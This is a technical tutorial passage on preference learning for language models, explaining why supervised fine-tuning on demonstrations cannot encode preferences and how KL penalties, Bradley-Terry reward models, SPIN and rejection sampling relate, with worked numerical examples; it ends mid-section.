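# Why supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations cannot express preferences, and how a KL penalty keeps preference optimisation near the base policy

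## Demonstrations, comparisons and the distance between two policies

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers first pretrain it on a very large amount of text, then adjust it so that it answers questions and follows instructions. One way to adjust it is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers that people have written. Another is preference optimisation, in which people pick the better of two answers and developers train the model on those picks or on a score fitted to them.

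SFT gives the model no information about which of two answers is better. Preference optimisation does, but the score it raises is a stand-in for what people want, and optimising that score too hard can make the answers worse. Developers have therefore usually kept the model close to its starting point with a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, but some recent recipes omit it. Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, lists examples from 2026, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

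### Policies and log-probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token, appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the response ends. The probability of a whole response $y$, made of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, is the product of the token probabilities along the way:

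$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) set up a language model this way and treated it as a *policy*. In reinforcement learning (training by trial and score), a policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action available in a situation. Here the prompt is the situation, the complete response is the action, and $\pi$ stands for the policy. Their model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-2, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In some of their tasks it wrote continuations of 24 tokens, so the policy spread its probability over roughly $10^{113}$ possible responses. That is too many to list, so one can only sample from the distribution or compute the probability of a particular response.

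Those probabilities are tiny. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has probability $2^{-200}$, or about $6\times10^{-61}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point. Taking logarithms avoids this by turning the product into a sum, here $200 \ln 0.5 \approx -138.6$. The sum also gives each token its own term, which is convenient in training code. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, writes the standard training loss as minus the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in each example, averaged over the examples. SFT applies the same loss to demonstrations.

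The difference between two log-probabilities is the log of the ratio of the probabilities. If policy A gives a response a log-probability of −138.6 and policy B gives it −136.6, then B is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely to produce it.

### One prompt, two kinds of data

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on answers from several language models. Someone asked who the South African president is. One model's answer was "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4's answer named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

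That record is a comparison, consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a verdict that one response is better than the other. A demonstration for the same prompt would hold only one response, perhaps a sentence naming Ramaphosa, so it would lack an answer labelled as worse. The comparison does not record whether GPT-4's answer won for the right name, the full sentence, the caveat, or some other reason. It also does not show that the winning answer is good, since the person could still have picked one of the answers if both models had named Zuma.

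Demonstrations and comparisons also differ in who writes the text. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) had labellers write summaries as demonstrations. For each comparison, they sampled two summaries from the model in training and had labellers choose the better one, so the comparisons include the model's own mistakes. Liu and colleagues add a practical reason for collecting comparisons: for many qualities, choosing between two candidates is much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch.

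### The three-stage pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic way of using both demonstrations and comparisons. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 in three stages to produce InstructGPT.

1. **SFT.** Labellers wrote demonstrations, and the team trained GPT-3 to raise the probability of the demonstrated responses. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
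2. **Reward modelling.** For 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine model outputs. A ranking of $K$ outputs contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36. The team fitted a *reward model* to them: a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** Starting from the SFT model, the policy generated responses to 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored the responses, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifted probability towards those that scored well. A KL penalty, measured from the SFT model, limited the drift.

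Developers can repeat the second and third stages with fresh comparisons from the improved policy, though most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from its supervised models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026) treats this pipeline as one part of current practice. Developers still begin with SFT and tune on preferences, but they now add reinforcement learning on tasks where answers can be verified.

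### From comparisons to scores

A reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the rule has to allow for noise. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, with scores $r(a)$ and $r(b)$,

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b)=\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

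The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. The lead is the logarithm of the odds that people choose $a$. Training fits the scores by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(\text{winner})-r(\text{loser}))$ over the recorded comparisons. The loss for a pair is 0.31 when the winner is one point ahead and 1.31 when it is one point behind.

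Now add a constant $c$ to every score for a prompt:

$$\sigma\big((r(a)+c)-(r(b)+c)\big)=\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)$$

Adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, because the constant cancels. Scores of 2 and 1 predict exactly the same choices as scores of 102 and 101, so we cannot tell them apart from comparisons, however many we collect. The constant may even differ from prompt to prompt, since labellers only compare answers to the same prompt. A score of 5 is therefore neither good nor bad in itself. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero. Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labellers' demonstrations. This fixes one overall constant but not the separate constants for each prompt.

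Multiplying the scores, however, does change the predictions. Doubling every score turns a one-point lead into a two-point lead and raises the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.88. The unit of reward is therefore meaningful, which becomes important when a penalty is weighed against the reward.

Bradley-Terry is also an assumption about people, and Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list ways it fails. Preferences can be circular, with $a$ preferred to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, which no set of scores can reproduce. People also differ, and the scores don't show how. If 60% of choices favour $a$ over $b$, the fitted lead is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41 points, whether each labeller is inconsistent or two groups consistently disagree. So the *proxy reward*, the score that training optimises, can differ from the *true reward*, the quality it is meant to measure,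 even before optimisation begins.

### KL divergence and its two directions

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of responses, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

To compute the KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$, we take the logarithm of each response's probability under $P$ divided by its probability under $Q$, then average these logarithms, weighted by $P$'s probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

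The order matters because the leading distribution, the one written first, supplies the weights. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and let $P=(0.5,\,0.5)$ and $Q=(0.9,\,0.1)$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.1}=-0.29+0.80=0.51$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,P)=0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5}=0.53-0.16=0.37$$

Engineers do speak of "KL distance", but a true distance would be the same both ways.

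In training, one of the two distributions stays fixed. Call it the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and call the policy in training $\pi$. When the reference leads, the quantity is the *forward* KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi)$. It is large when $\pi$ gives too little probability to responses that the reference often produces, so the error it punishes is omission. When the policy in training leads, the quantity is the *reverse* KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. It is large when $\pi$ often produces responses that are improbable under the reference, so the error it punishes is intrusion. A few two-response cases show how sharply they differ:

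| Reference | Policy in training | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 0.69 | infinite |
| (1, 0) | (0.99, 0.01) | infinite | 0.01 |

If a policy drops one of two equally common answers, its reverse KL is at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. If it produces an answer that has zero probability under the reference, even one time in a hundred, its reverse KL is infinite, because the ratio inside the logarithm has a zero denominator. Under forward KL, dropping the common answer gives an infinite value and adding the new answer gives a finite one.

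Ordinary language models end with a softmax function, which gives every token a positive probability, so the divergence is finite. It can still be large when the policy favours a response that is very unlikely under the reference. If the policy gives a response probability 0.5 and the reference gives it one in a billion, that response contributes about 10 nats. Small differences can also add up, because the divergence over whole responses is the sum of the average divergences at each token. An average of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 200-token response.

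The KL penalty in reinforcement learning uses the reverse direction: training subtracts $\beta$ times $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward, where $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. SFT corresponds to the forward direction, as Lambert shows, with the demonstration data as the first argument. Textbooks call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", a mode being a cluster of probable responses. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) qualifies those labels by noting that the two directions can favour different solutions when the model family is not expressive enough. A policy that could copy its target exactly would bring either divergence to zero. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the two as penalties when training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model, on mathematics, and reports better results with reverse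 KL. It suggests that forward KL kept the policy's outputs more varied than the task needed.

### Which policy serves as the reference

The reference is usually the SFT model. Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both measured drift from it, Wu and colleagues used "typically our best supervised policy", and in 2026 Liu and colleagues still give the SFT model as the typical choice. This is easy to miss because engineers call the raw pretrained network the "base model", which sounds like the "base policy" used as the reference in training.

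A pretrained model and an SFT model behave very differently. When Lambert gave the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B the opening words of a sentence about the US president in 2006, it supplied George W. Bush and then rambled on about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. A KL penalty measured from that model would penalise the policy for moving away from such rambling. An SFT model already answers in the right form. Many of the comparisons also come from the SFT model, so the reward model has been trained on responses like those it produces. Stiennon and colleagues say that one purpose of their penalty is to keep the policy's outputs from becoming too different from those the reward model was trained on.

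Some work uses a reference policy other than the SFT model. Ziegler and colleagues, who had no SFT stage on demonstrations of the task, used the pretrained GPT-2. For their experiments on writing style, they first trained it further on the text of books. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also allows the reference to change during training, for example to the policy from the previous round.

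## What training on demonstrations leaves out

SFT trains a policy to answer as its demonstrators did, in the same proportions, regardless of how good the answers are. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this the behaviourist approach. Developers who want good summaries train the model to imitate examples of them, without defining what makes a summary good.

### The SFT loss as a KL divergence

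Let $\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the demonstrators answer prompt $x$ with response $y$. Averaged over the answers they give, the SFT loss for that prompt is

$$L(\pi)=-\sum_y \pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)\,\ln \pi(y\mid x)$$

Adding and subtracting $\sum_y \pi_{\text{data}}\ln\pi_{\text{data}}$ splits the loss into two parts:

$$L(\pi)=\underbrace{-\sum_y \pi_{\text{data}}\ln \pi_{\text{data}}}_{\text{entropy of the data}}+\underbrace{\sum_y \pi_{\text{data}}\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}}{\pi}}_{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{data}}\,\Vert\,\pi)}$$

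The entropy measures how varied the demonstrators' answers are. Training the policy cannot change it, so any fall in the loss is an equal fall in the forward KL from the data to the policy. Chaudhari and colleagues derive the same identity for pretraining, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning share an objective and differ only in the text they use.

The best SFT can do is therefore to bring that KL to zero by reproducing the demonstrators' mixture of answers. Suppose ten writers answer the same prompt, and six of them write response P while four write response Q:

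| Policy's probabilities for (P, Q) | SFT loss | KL from the data |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.673 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.020 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.984 | 0.311 |
| (1, 0) | infinite | infinite |

A policy that always answers P has an infinite loss, even if every reader prefers P.

Most SFT datasets have one response per prompt, so the mixture usually appears across similar prompts rather than within a single one. If writers answered 60 of 100 similar questions in one style and 40 in another, a policy that has not memorised the individual prompts will use the first style about 60% of the time. Enough training would move nearly all the probability for each prompt onto its one response.

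### Opposite preferences, identical demonstrations

The case that this loss cannot express a preference rests on three premises.

1. The loss depends only on which responses the demonstrators gave and how often they gave them. Nothing else about the responses enters the formula.
2. A preference relates two responses to the same prompt, and the demonstrators may never have written one of them.
3. Opposite preferences can go with the same demonstrations. Writers may produce an answer often because it is short, familiar or easy to check, whether or not readers like it.

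So each policy has the same loss whichever ranking is true, and minimising the loss leads to the same policy. Statisticians call such a ranking *non-identifiable*, meaning that no number of demonstrations can determine it.

In the example of the ten writers, P is the bare name of South Africa's president and Q is the name with advice to check a recent source. In one group of readers, 80% might prefer P, while in another, 80% might prefer Q. The demonstrations are the same for both groups, so SFT converges to the same policy, which gives P with probability 0.6 and Q with probability 0.4. If the majority's favourite scores 1 and the other answer scores 0, this policy averages 0.6 with the first group and 0.4 with the second. A policy that always gave the majority's favourite would score 1 with either group.

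A million more demonstrations would make the estimate of 0.6 more precise but would not show which answer readers prefer. Ten comparisons would be more informative, since readers would choose P about eight times in one group and about twice in the other.

A third response, R, may be better than both P and Q even though nobody wrote it, perhaps because it takes an hour of research. SFT's target probability for R is zero, the same as for gibberish.

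Demonstrations are still useful. If the demonstrators are always right, a policy that copies them exactly is always right. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, work out when such copying succeeds. They judge a policy by its average reward and require only that it do nearly as well as the demonstrator. A maths question can have millions of valid answers, and a user needs only one.

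Likelihood training meets that standard if the demonstrator belongs to a known, small class of policies. For a demonstrator who is always right, the shortfall in reward shrinks roughly as $\log|\Pi|/m$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class and $m$ is the number of demonstrations. But this assumption covers how particular people write as well as what counts as correct. If ten questions have three correct answers each, a perfect demonstrator could use any non-empty subset of the correct answers to each question, choosing evenly among them. There are seven such subsets per question, so there are $7^{10}$, or about 282 million, different perfect demonstrators of this kind.

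Joshi and colleagues then assume less about the writers. They assume only that the reward function marking correct answers belongs to a known, small class. They prove that likelihood training can fail under this assumption, and they give a different learning rule that succeeds. So a model can learn about quality from demonstrations, but the extra information comes from the developer's assumptions about rewards, which the SFT loss does not use.

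### What one demonstration does to the other responses

Probabilities sum to one, so raising one response must lower others. That might look like a judgement against them. To see what it actually is, take a policy that chooses among three responses using a softmax over three numbers called logits:

$$\pi_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For one demonstration of P, the loss is $-\ln\pi_P$. Gradient descent moves each logit in the direction

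$$-\frac{\partial(-\ln \pi_P)}{\partial z_k}=\mathbf{1}[k=P]-\pi_k$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=P]$ is 1 for the demonstrated response and 0 for the others. Start with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and take one step with a learning rate of 0.1:

| Response | Probability before | Push on the logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (demonstrated) | 0.200 | +0.8 | 0.220 |
| Q | 0.300 | −0.3 | 0.296 |
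| R | 0.500 | −0.5 | 0.484 |

The demonstration pushes Q and R down by an amount equal to each answer's current probability, regardless of quality. Suppose R is a harmless rewording of P, while Q invents a fact. R is still pushed down more because it is more probable. The ratio of Q to R rises from 0.600 to 0.612, so demonstrating a good answer has made the invented fact more likely relative to the harmless rewording.

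In a language model, the same arithmetic applies at every token, with one logit for each entry in the vocabulary. Suppose a demonstration reads "The president is Cyril Ramaphosa", and treat each word as one token. After "The", the model gives "president" a probability of 0.2 because it favours "current". After "is", it gives "Cyril" a probability of 0.2 because it favours "Jacob". Each of these two words adds $\ln 5$, or 1.61, to the loss, even though the first difference is about phrasing and the second is about who governs the country.

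Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, make this point about summaries, where a hallucination is a far more serious error than a poorly chosen synonym. They add that likelihood training gives probability to every response in the dataset, including the poor ones. If one demonstration in ten contains a mistake, the SFT loss is lowest when the policy also makes that mistake 10% of the time. Cutting the rate to 0.1% raises the loss by 0.37 nats.

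### Why rejected answers can become more likely

In the three-response example, both undemonstrated responses lost probability. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, found the opposite in a small language model, OPT-350M. They fine-tuned it on only the chosen replies from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose between two replies to the same conversation. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected replies rose together during training, although the model never trained on the rejected ones, and some rejected replies ended up more probable than the chosen ones.

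Hong and colleagues argue that the probability of rejected replies rose because the loss has no term that penalises them. The missing term explains why nothing prevented the rise, but not what caused it. The likely cause is that a network computes all its probabilities from shared parameters, so training on one text also changes the probabilities of others.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* asks how learning one response changes the probability of another response to the same prompt. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out the underlying formula, which comes from Ren and Sutherland. For a small learning rate $\eta$, training on response $y$ to prompt $x$ changes the log-probabilities at another prompt $x'$ by approximately

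$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x')\;\mathcal{K}(x',x)\;\mathcal{G}(x,y)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at the training example. In the three-response case it is $(-0.8,\,0.3,\,0.5)$, which is the pushes in the table with their signs reversed. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly a change at $x$ affects the logits at $x'$ through the shared parameters, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. The formula applies directly to a single token, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends it to whole responses.

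A single shared parameter is enough to reverse the result for Q. Suppose P and Q are both conversational replies, R is a fragment of a web page, and we add a parameter that raises the logits of P and Q equally. The push on this parameter is the sum of the pushes on P and Q, $0.8-0.3=+0.5$, and it applies to both logits. The net push on Q is then $-0.3+0.5=+0.2$. After one step at the same learning rate, Q's probability rises from 0.300 to 0.303, whereas without the shared parameter it fell to 0.296. The demonstration of P has trained the policy to produce conversational replies, which makes Q more likely too.

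In HH-RLHF, the chosen and rejected replies to a prompt address the same person on the same subject in the same register. They also share most of the features that distinguish them from other text.

A rise in the probability of both replies does no harm by itself, because a preference depends on the gap between them. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured that gap in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, also trained only on the preferred HH-RLHF replies. On pairs held out from training, the SFT model gave the higher probability to the reply that people had rejected. Both experiments show that the failure occurs, but they used small models and the same dataset, so they don't show how common it is. Selecting better training responses can help in some settings. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) found SFT on chosen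 responses ineffective on general instructions, whereas *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) found it as good as the best contrastive method on carefully curated code completions.

### Inferring a ranking from what people write

The non-identifiability argument allows any relation, or none, between how often people write an answer and how good it is. *Inverse reinforcement learning* assumes a definite relation and works backwards from behaviour to the reward behind it. A common assumption is that people choose a response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

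$$\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)\propto e^{r(x,y)}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r(x,P)-r(x,Q)=\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(P\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(Q\mid x)}$$

The ten writers' choices then do reveal a ranking. Their six-to-four split gives P a lead of $\ln 1.5$, or 0.41 points, the same lead that the Bradley-Terry model gives when 60% of readers choose P. If the assumption holds, demonstrations contain the same kind of information as comparisons, and a policy that matches the frequencies in the demonstrations has learned it.

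The assumption requires writers to produce more often what readers like more, and by a known amount. It also takes for granted that writers have no habits of their own. Suppose that, quality aside, they would produce the responses with default probabilities $\pi_0$, and that reward shifts them away from those defaults:

$$\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)}$$

With defaults of 0.5 and 0.5, P still leads by 0.41. But if writers habitually produce P nine times in ten, producing it only six times in ten suggests that something drew them towards Q. P's lead becomes $\ln 1.5-\ln 9=-1.79$, so Q is the better answer by a wide margin. The same ten demonstrations support either ranking, depending on the defaults, which nobody has measured.

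Li, Li and colleagues use a reference policy as the default. They look for the reward function whose KL-penalised policy makes the demonstrations most probable, and *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) uses the same kind of maximum-likelihood formulation. Their simplest example has one prompt, three possible responses, a reference that gives each a third, and a single demonstration, of $y_3$. SFT moves all the probability to $y_3$. With rewards limited to between 0 and $R$, inverse reinforcement learning gives

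$$\pi(y_3)=\frac{e^{R/\beta}}{2+e^{R/\beta}}$$

and divides the rest equally between $y_1$ and $y_2$. With $R/\beta=1$, $y_3$ gets 0.58 and the others 0.21 each. With $R/\beta=3$, $y_3$ gets 0.91, and with $R/\beta=10$ it gets more than 0.999. The method avoids SFT's extreme answer because the rewards have an upper limit. As the limit rises, the solution approaches the SFT solution. At no setting does the demonstration rank $y_1$ against $y_2$.

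In practice, both of Li, Li and colleagues' algorithms still did better than plain SFT. On the held-out HH-RLHF pairs, they gave the preferred replies higher probability than the rejected ones, while plain SFT did the reverse. The test favours them somewhat, because their "demonstrations" had already won a human comparison and so carried preference information. For their main experiment with an explicit reward model, the researchers added more by keeping only the 10,000 replies that a separate reward model scored highest.

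Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) take the objection further in *Beyond Imitation*. They prove that the SFT objective is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a form of inverse reinforcement learning, and conclude that an SFT model contains an implicit reward for every token. They extract this reward by comparing the SFT model with a baseline, then use it for reinforcement learning. The resulting models outperform the SFT models in tests of instruction following.

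The result shows that there is more to gain from demonstrations than plain SFT extracts. It does not determine what readers prefer, because the extracted reward is chosen to explain the demonstrations. In the earlier example, the same demonstrations are consistent with the preferences of both groups of readers, so the procedure would extract the same reward for both, and that reward would favour the wrong answer for one group.

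Even where writers give better answers more often, a dataset with one answer per prompt provides little evidence of those frequencies. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset with 2,243 prompts, of which 95.8% have exactly one accepted response. One observation cannot distinguish an answer that 95% of experts would give from one that 30% would give. Pooling across prompts recovers broad habits, such as how often experts add a caveat, but seldom the ranking of two answers to the same question. The dataset also contains 5,329 distinct rejected responses, more than twice the number of accepted ones, and SFT on the accepted responses would discard them all.

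### Using the model's own answers as the losers

Demonstrations don't include worse answers to compare against, but the model can generate them. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method based on this idea, called SPIN. It starts with an SFT model and the demonstrations used to train it. For each prompt, the current model generates an answer, and training treats the demonstration as the winner and the generated answer as the loser. The improved model then generates new losers for the next round.

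One prompt in the SPIN paper is a question about how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The demonstration included a disclaimer about having no current data and listed buses as historically the most popular option. The SFT model generated precise percentages that were probably invented. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer included a disclaimer about lacking current statistics and gave no percentages.

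Let $y$ be the demonstration, $y'$ the generated answer, and $\pi_t$ the policy at the start of round $t$. SPIN minimises the average of

$$\ell\!\left(\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right),\qquad \ell(m)=\ln(1+e^{-m})$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The quantity in brackets is a margin. It is positive when training has raised the demonstration's log-probability by more than the generated answer's.

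This looks like learning from comparisons, but Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that a close variant is SFT. In their version the loss is linear in the margin, and the losing answers come from the policy in training. The demonstration then contributes the ordinary SFT gradient. The generated answers contribute a term whose average is zero:

$$\sum_{y'}\pi(y'\mid x)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y'\mid x)=\sum_{y'}\nabla\pi(y'\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

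The probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero. In the three-response policy, treating P as the loser pushes P's logit by $-0.8$, and treating Q or R as the loser pushes it by $+0.2$. The policy generates P with probability 0.2 and one of the others with probability 0.8, so the average push is $0.2(-0.8)+0.8(0.2)=0$. The pushes on the logits of Q and R also average to zero. Each generated answer moves the policy, but these movements cancel on average, leaving only the SFT update. The theorem holds for any type of model.

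SPIN, as Chen and colleagues run it, differs from this variant in two ways. It samples the losing answers from the frozen policy $\pi_t$, so the cancellation is exact only at the start of a round, before $\pi$ has moved. It also uses a logistic loss instead of a linear one. Chen and colleagues chose the logistic form because, with losing answers drawn from a frozen policy, a linear loss could fall without limit as training drove those answers' probabilities towards zero.

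The curve weights a pair with margin $m$ by $\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.5 at a margin of zero, 0.05 at 3 and 0.95 at −3. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the demonstration's margin is still small or negative. At the start of a round, every margin is zero and every weight is 0.5, so the expected gradient is still a multiple of the SFT gradient. After that, the two methods update the model differently.

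They have the same destination. Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN settles only where the policy equals the data distribution, provided the model can represent that distribution. If each round reaches its exact optimum, the next policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

When this is applied to the ten writers with $\lambda=2$, starting from a policy that gives P a probability of 0.2, successive rounds raise that probability to 0.38, 0.49 and 0.55, approaching 0.6. Readers' opinions of P and Q do not affect these values.

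The different route does seem to help on real, finite datasets. Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter SFT model, and SPIN raised its average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. Further SFT on the original data added less than one point. Li, Li and colleagues reran SPIN from the same model and found a smaller gain, from 59.48 to 61.02 after two rounds. These benchmarks mostly test knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, so the gains are weak evidence about preferences. The SFT model had evidently not learned everything it could from its demonstrations, and contrasting the demonstrations with its own answers brought the model closer to them.

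SPIN treats the demonstration as the winner of every pair, without anyone judging the two answers. This is reasonable while the demonstrators write better than the model, but when the model generates the better answer, SPIN still labels it the loser. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers limits the performance the method can reach.

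## Supervised training on data chosen by preference

A set of demonstrations cannot express a preference, but this limitation does not come from the SFT loss itself. Developers can use people's preferences to choose which responses the loss trains on.

Suppose a policy matches the ten writers' answers, giving P a probability of 0.6 and Q a probability of 0.4. It generates two responses, a reader picks the better one, and SFT trains on the pick. Both responses are P in 36% of pairs and Q in 16%, so the reader chooses between P and Q only in the remaining 48%. If 80% of readers prefer P, its share of the picks is $0.36+0.48\times0.8=0.744$. If 80% prefer Q, P's share is $0.36+0.48\times0.2=0.456$. Training on the demonstrations gave P a probability of 0.6 in both cases, whereas training on the picks with the same loss makes the policy depend on readers' preferences.

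### Keeping only the preferred responses

The simplest way to use a set of comparisons is to discard the rejected responses and run SFT on the rest. The preferences then determine which responses the model is trained on, but SFT doesn't use the answers they beat. A response that narrowly beat a good answer counts as much as one that beat gibberish, and if both answers in a pair are wrong, the preferred one is still added to the training set.

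The filter is also weak. When 80% of readers prefer P, the trained policy still gives Q about a quarter of the time. If developers generated fresh pairs from the trained policy and repeated the cycle, the probability of P would rise from 0.744 to 0.858 and then to 0.931, but a dataset collected only once allows just the first round, which reaches 0.744.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, tested the filter on summaries of Reddit posts, starting from an SFT version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. SFT on the preferred summaries brought no significant improvement. Those summaries came from a different but similarly trained SFT model, so imitating them taught the policy little. The paper's own method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy on both members of each pair without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge,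 DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a PPO policy's summaries.

Human labellers had already favoured preference-trained models over SFT models in Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries and in Ouyang and colleagues' work on InstructGPT. Those results show the value of the whole pipeline, but they do not isolate the effect of the loss, because the preference-trained models had also learned from comparisons that were not in the SFT models' training data.

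Rafailov and colleagues also ran a small human study. People compared each method's summaries with those of a PPO policy sampled at temperature 0, which means always taking the most probable token. The SFT model won 43% of its comparisons and DPO won 58%. With only 122 responses, the SFT figure has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so SFT and PPO may be tied. Sampling temperature mattered more than training method, since the same PPO policy sampled at temperature 1 won only 17% of its comparisons with the temperature 0 version.

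With a prompt that favoured concise summaries, GPT-4 gave SFT 32% and DPO 54%, a gap of 22 points compared with 15 for the human judges. Much of the later evidence on supervised methods comes from language-model judges.

### Sampling several answers and keeping the best

In *rejection sampling*, also called best-of-n fine-tuning, the current model generates several responses to a prompt, a judge ranks them, and SFT trains the model on the top one. The preference enters through the ranking. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, notes that people can do the judging at first and a reward model trained on their choices can then take over. The reward model can rank as many new responses as developers generate, without waiting for people to compare them.

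This method discards the other $n-1$ responses and the distances between their scores. It also cannot select an answer that the model never generates. If the model gives a good answer with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ samples is good is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $n=10$, that chance is about 65% when $p$ is 0.1 but only 1% when $p$ is 0.001.

Repetition helps if the samples are *on-policy*, meaning that they come from the policy as it now stands. The table follows an answer that starts at a probability of 0.01, with four samples per prompt, a judge that always recognises the good answer, and training that fits the selected responses exactly:

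| Round | Samples from the current policy | Samples from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.474 | 0.039 |
| 4 | 0.924 | 0.039 |

Four rounds of fresh sampling turn a rare answer into the usual one. More training on samples from the frozen starting policy only fits the same 4% more closely.

### Weighting responses by their reward

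A filter gives each response a weight of one or zero. *Reward-weighted regression* uses every response and multiplies its loss by $w=e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. Let $\mu(y\mid x)$ be the distribution that the responses come from. The average loss for a prompt is

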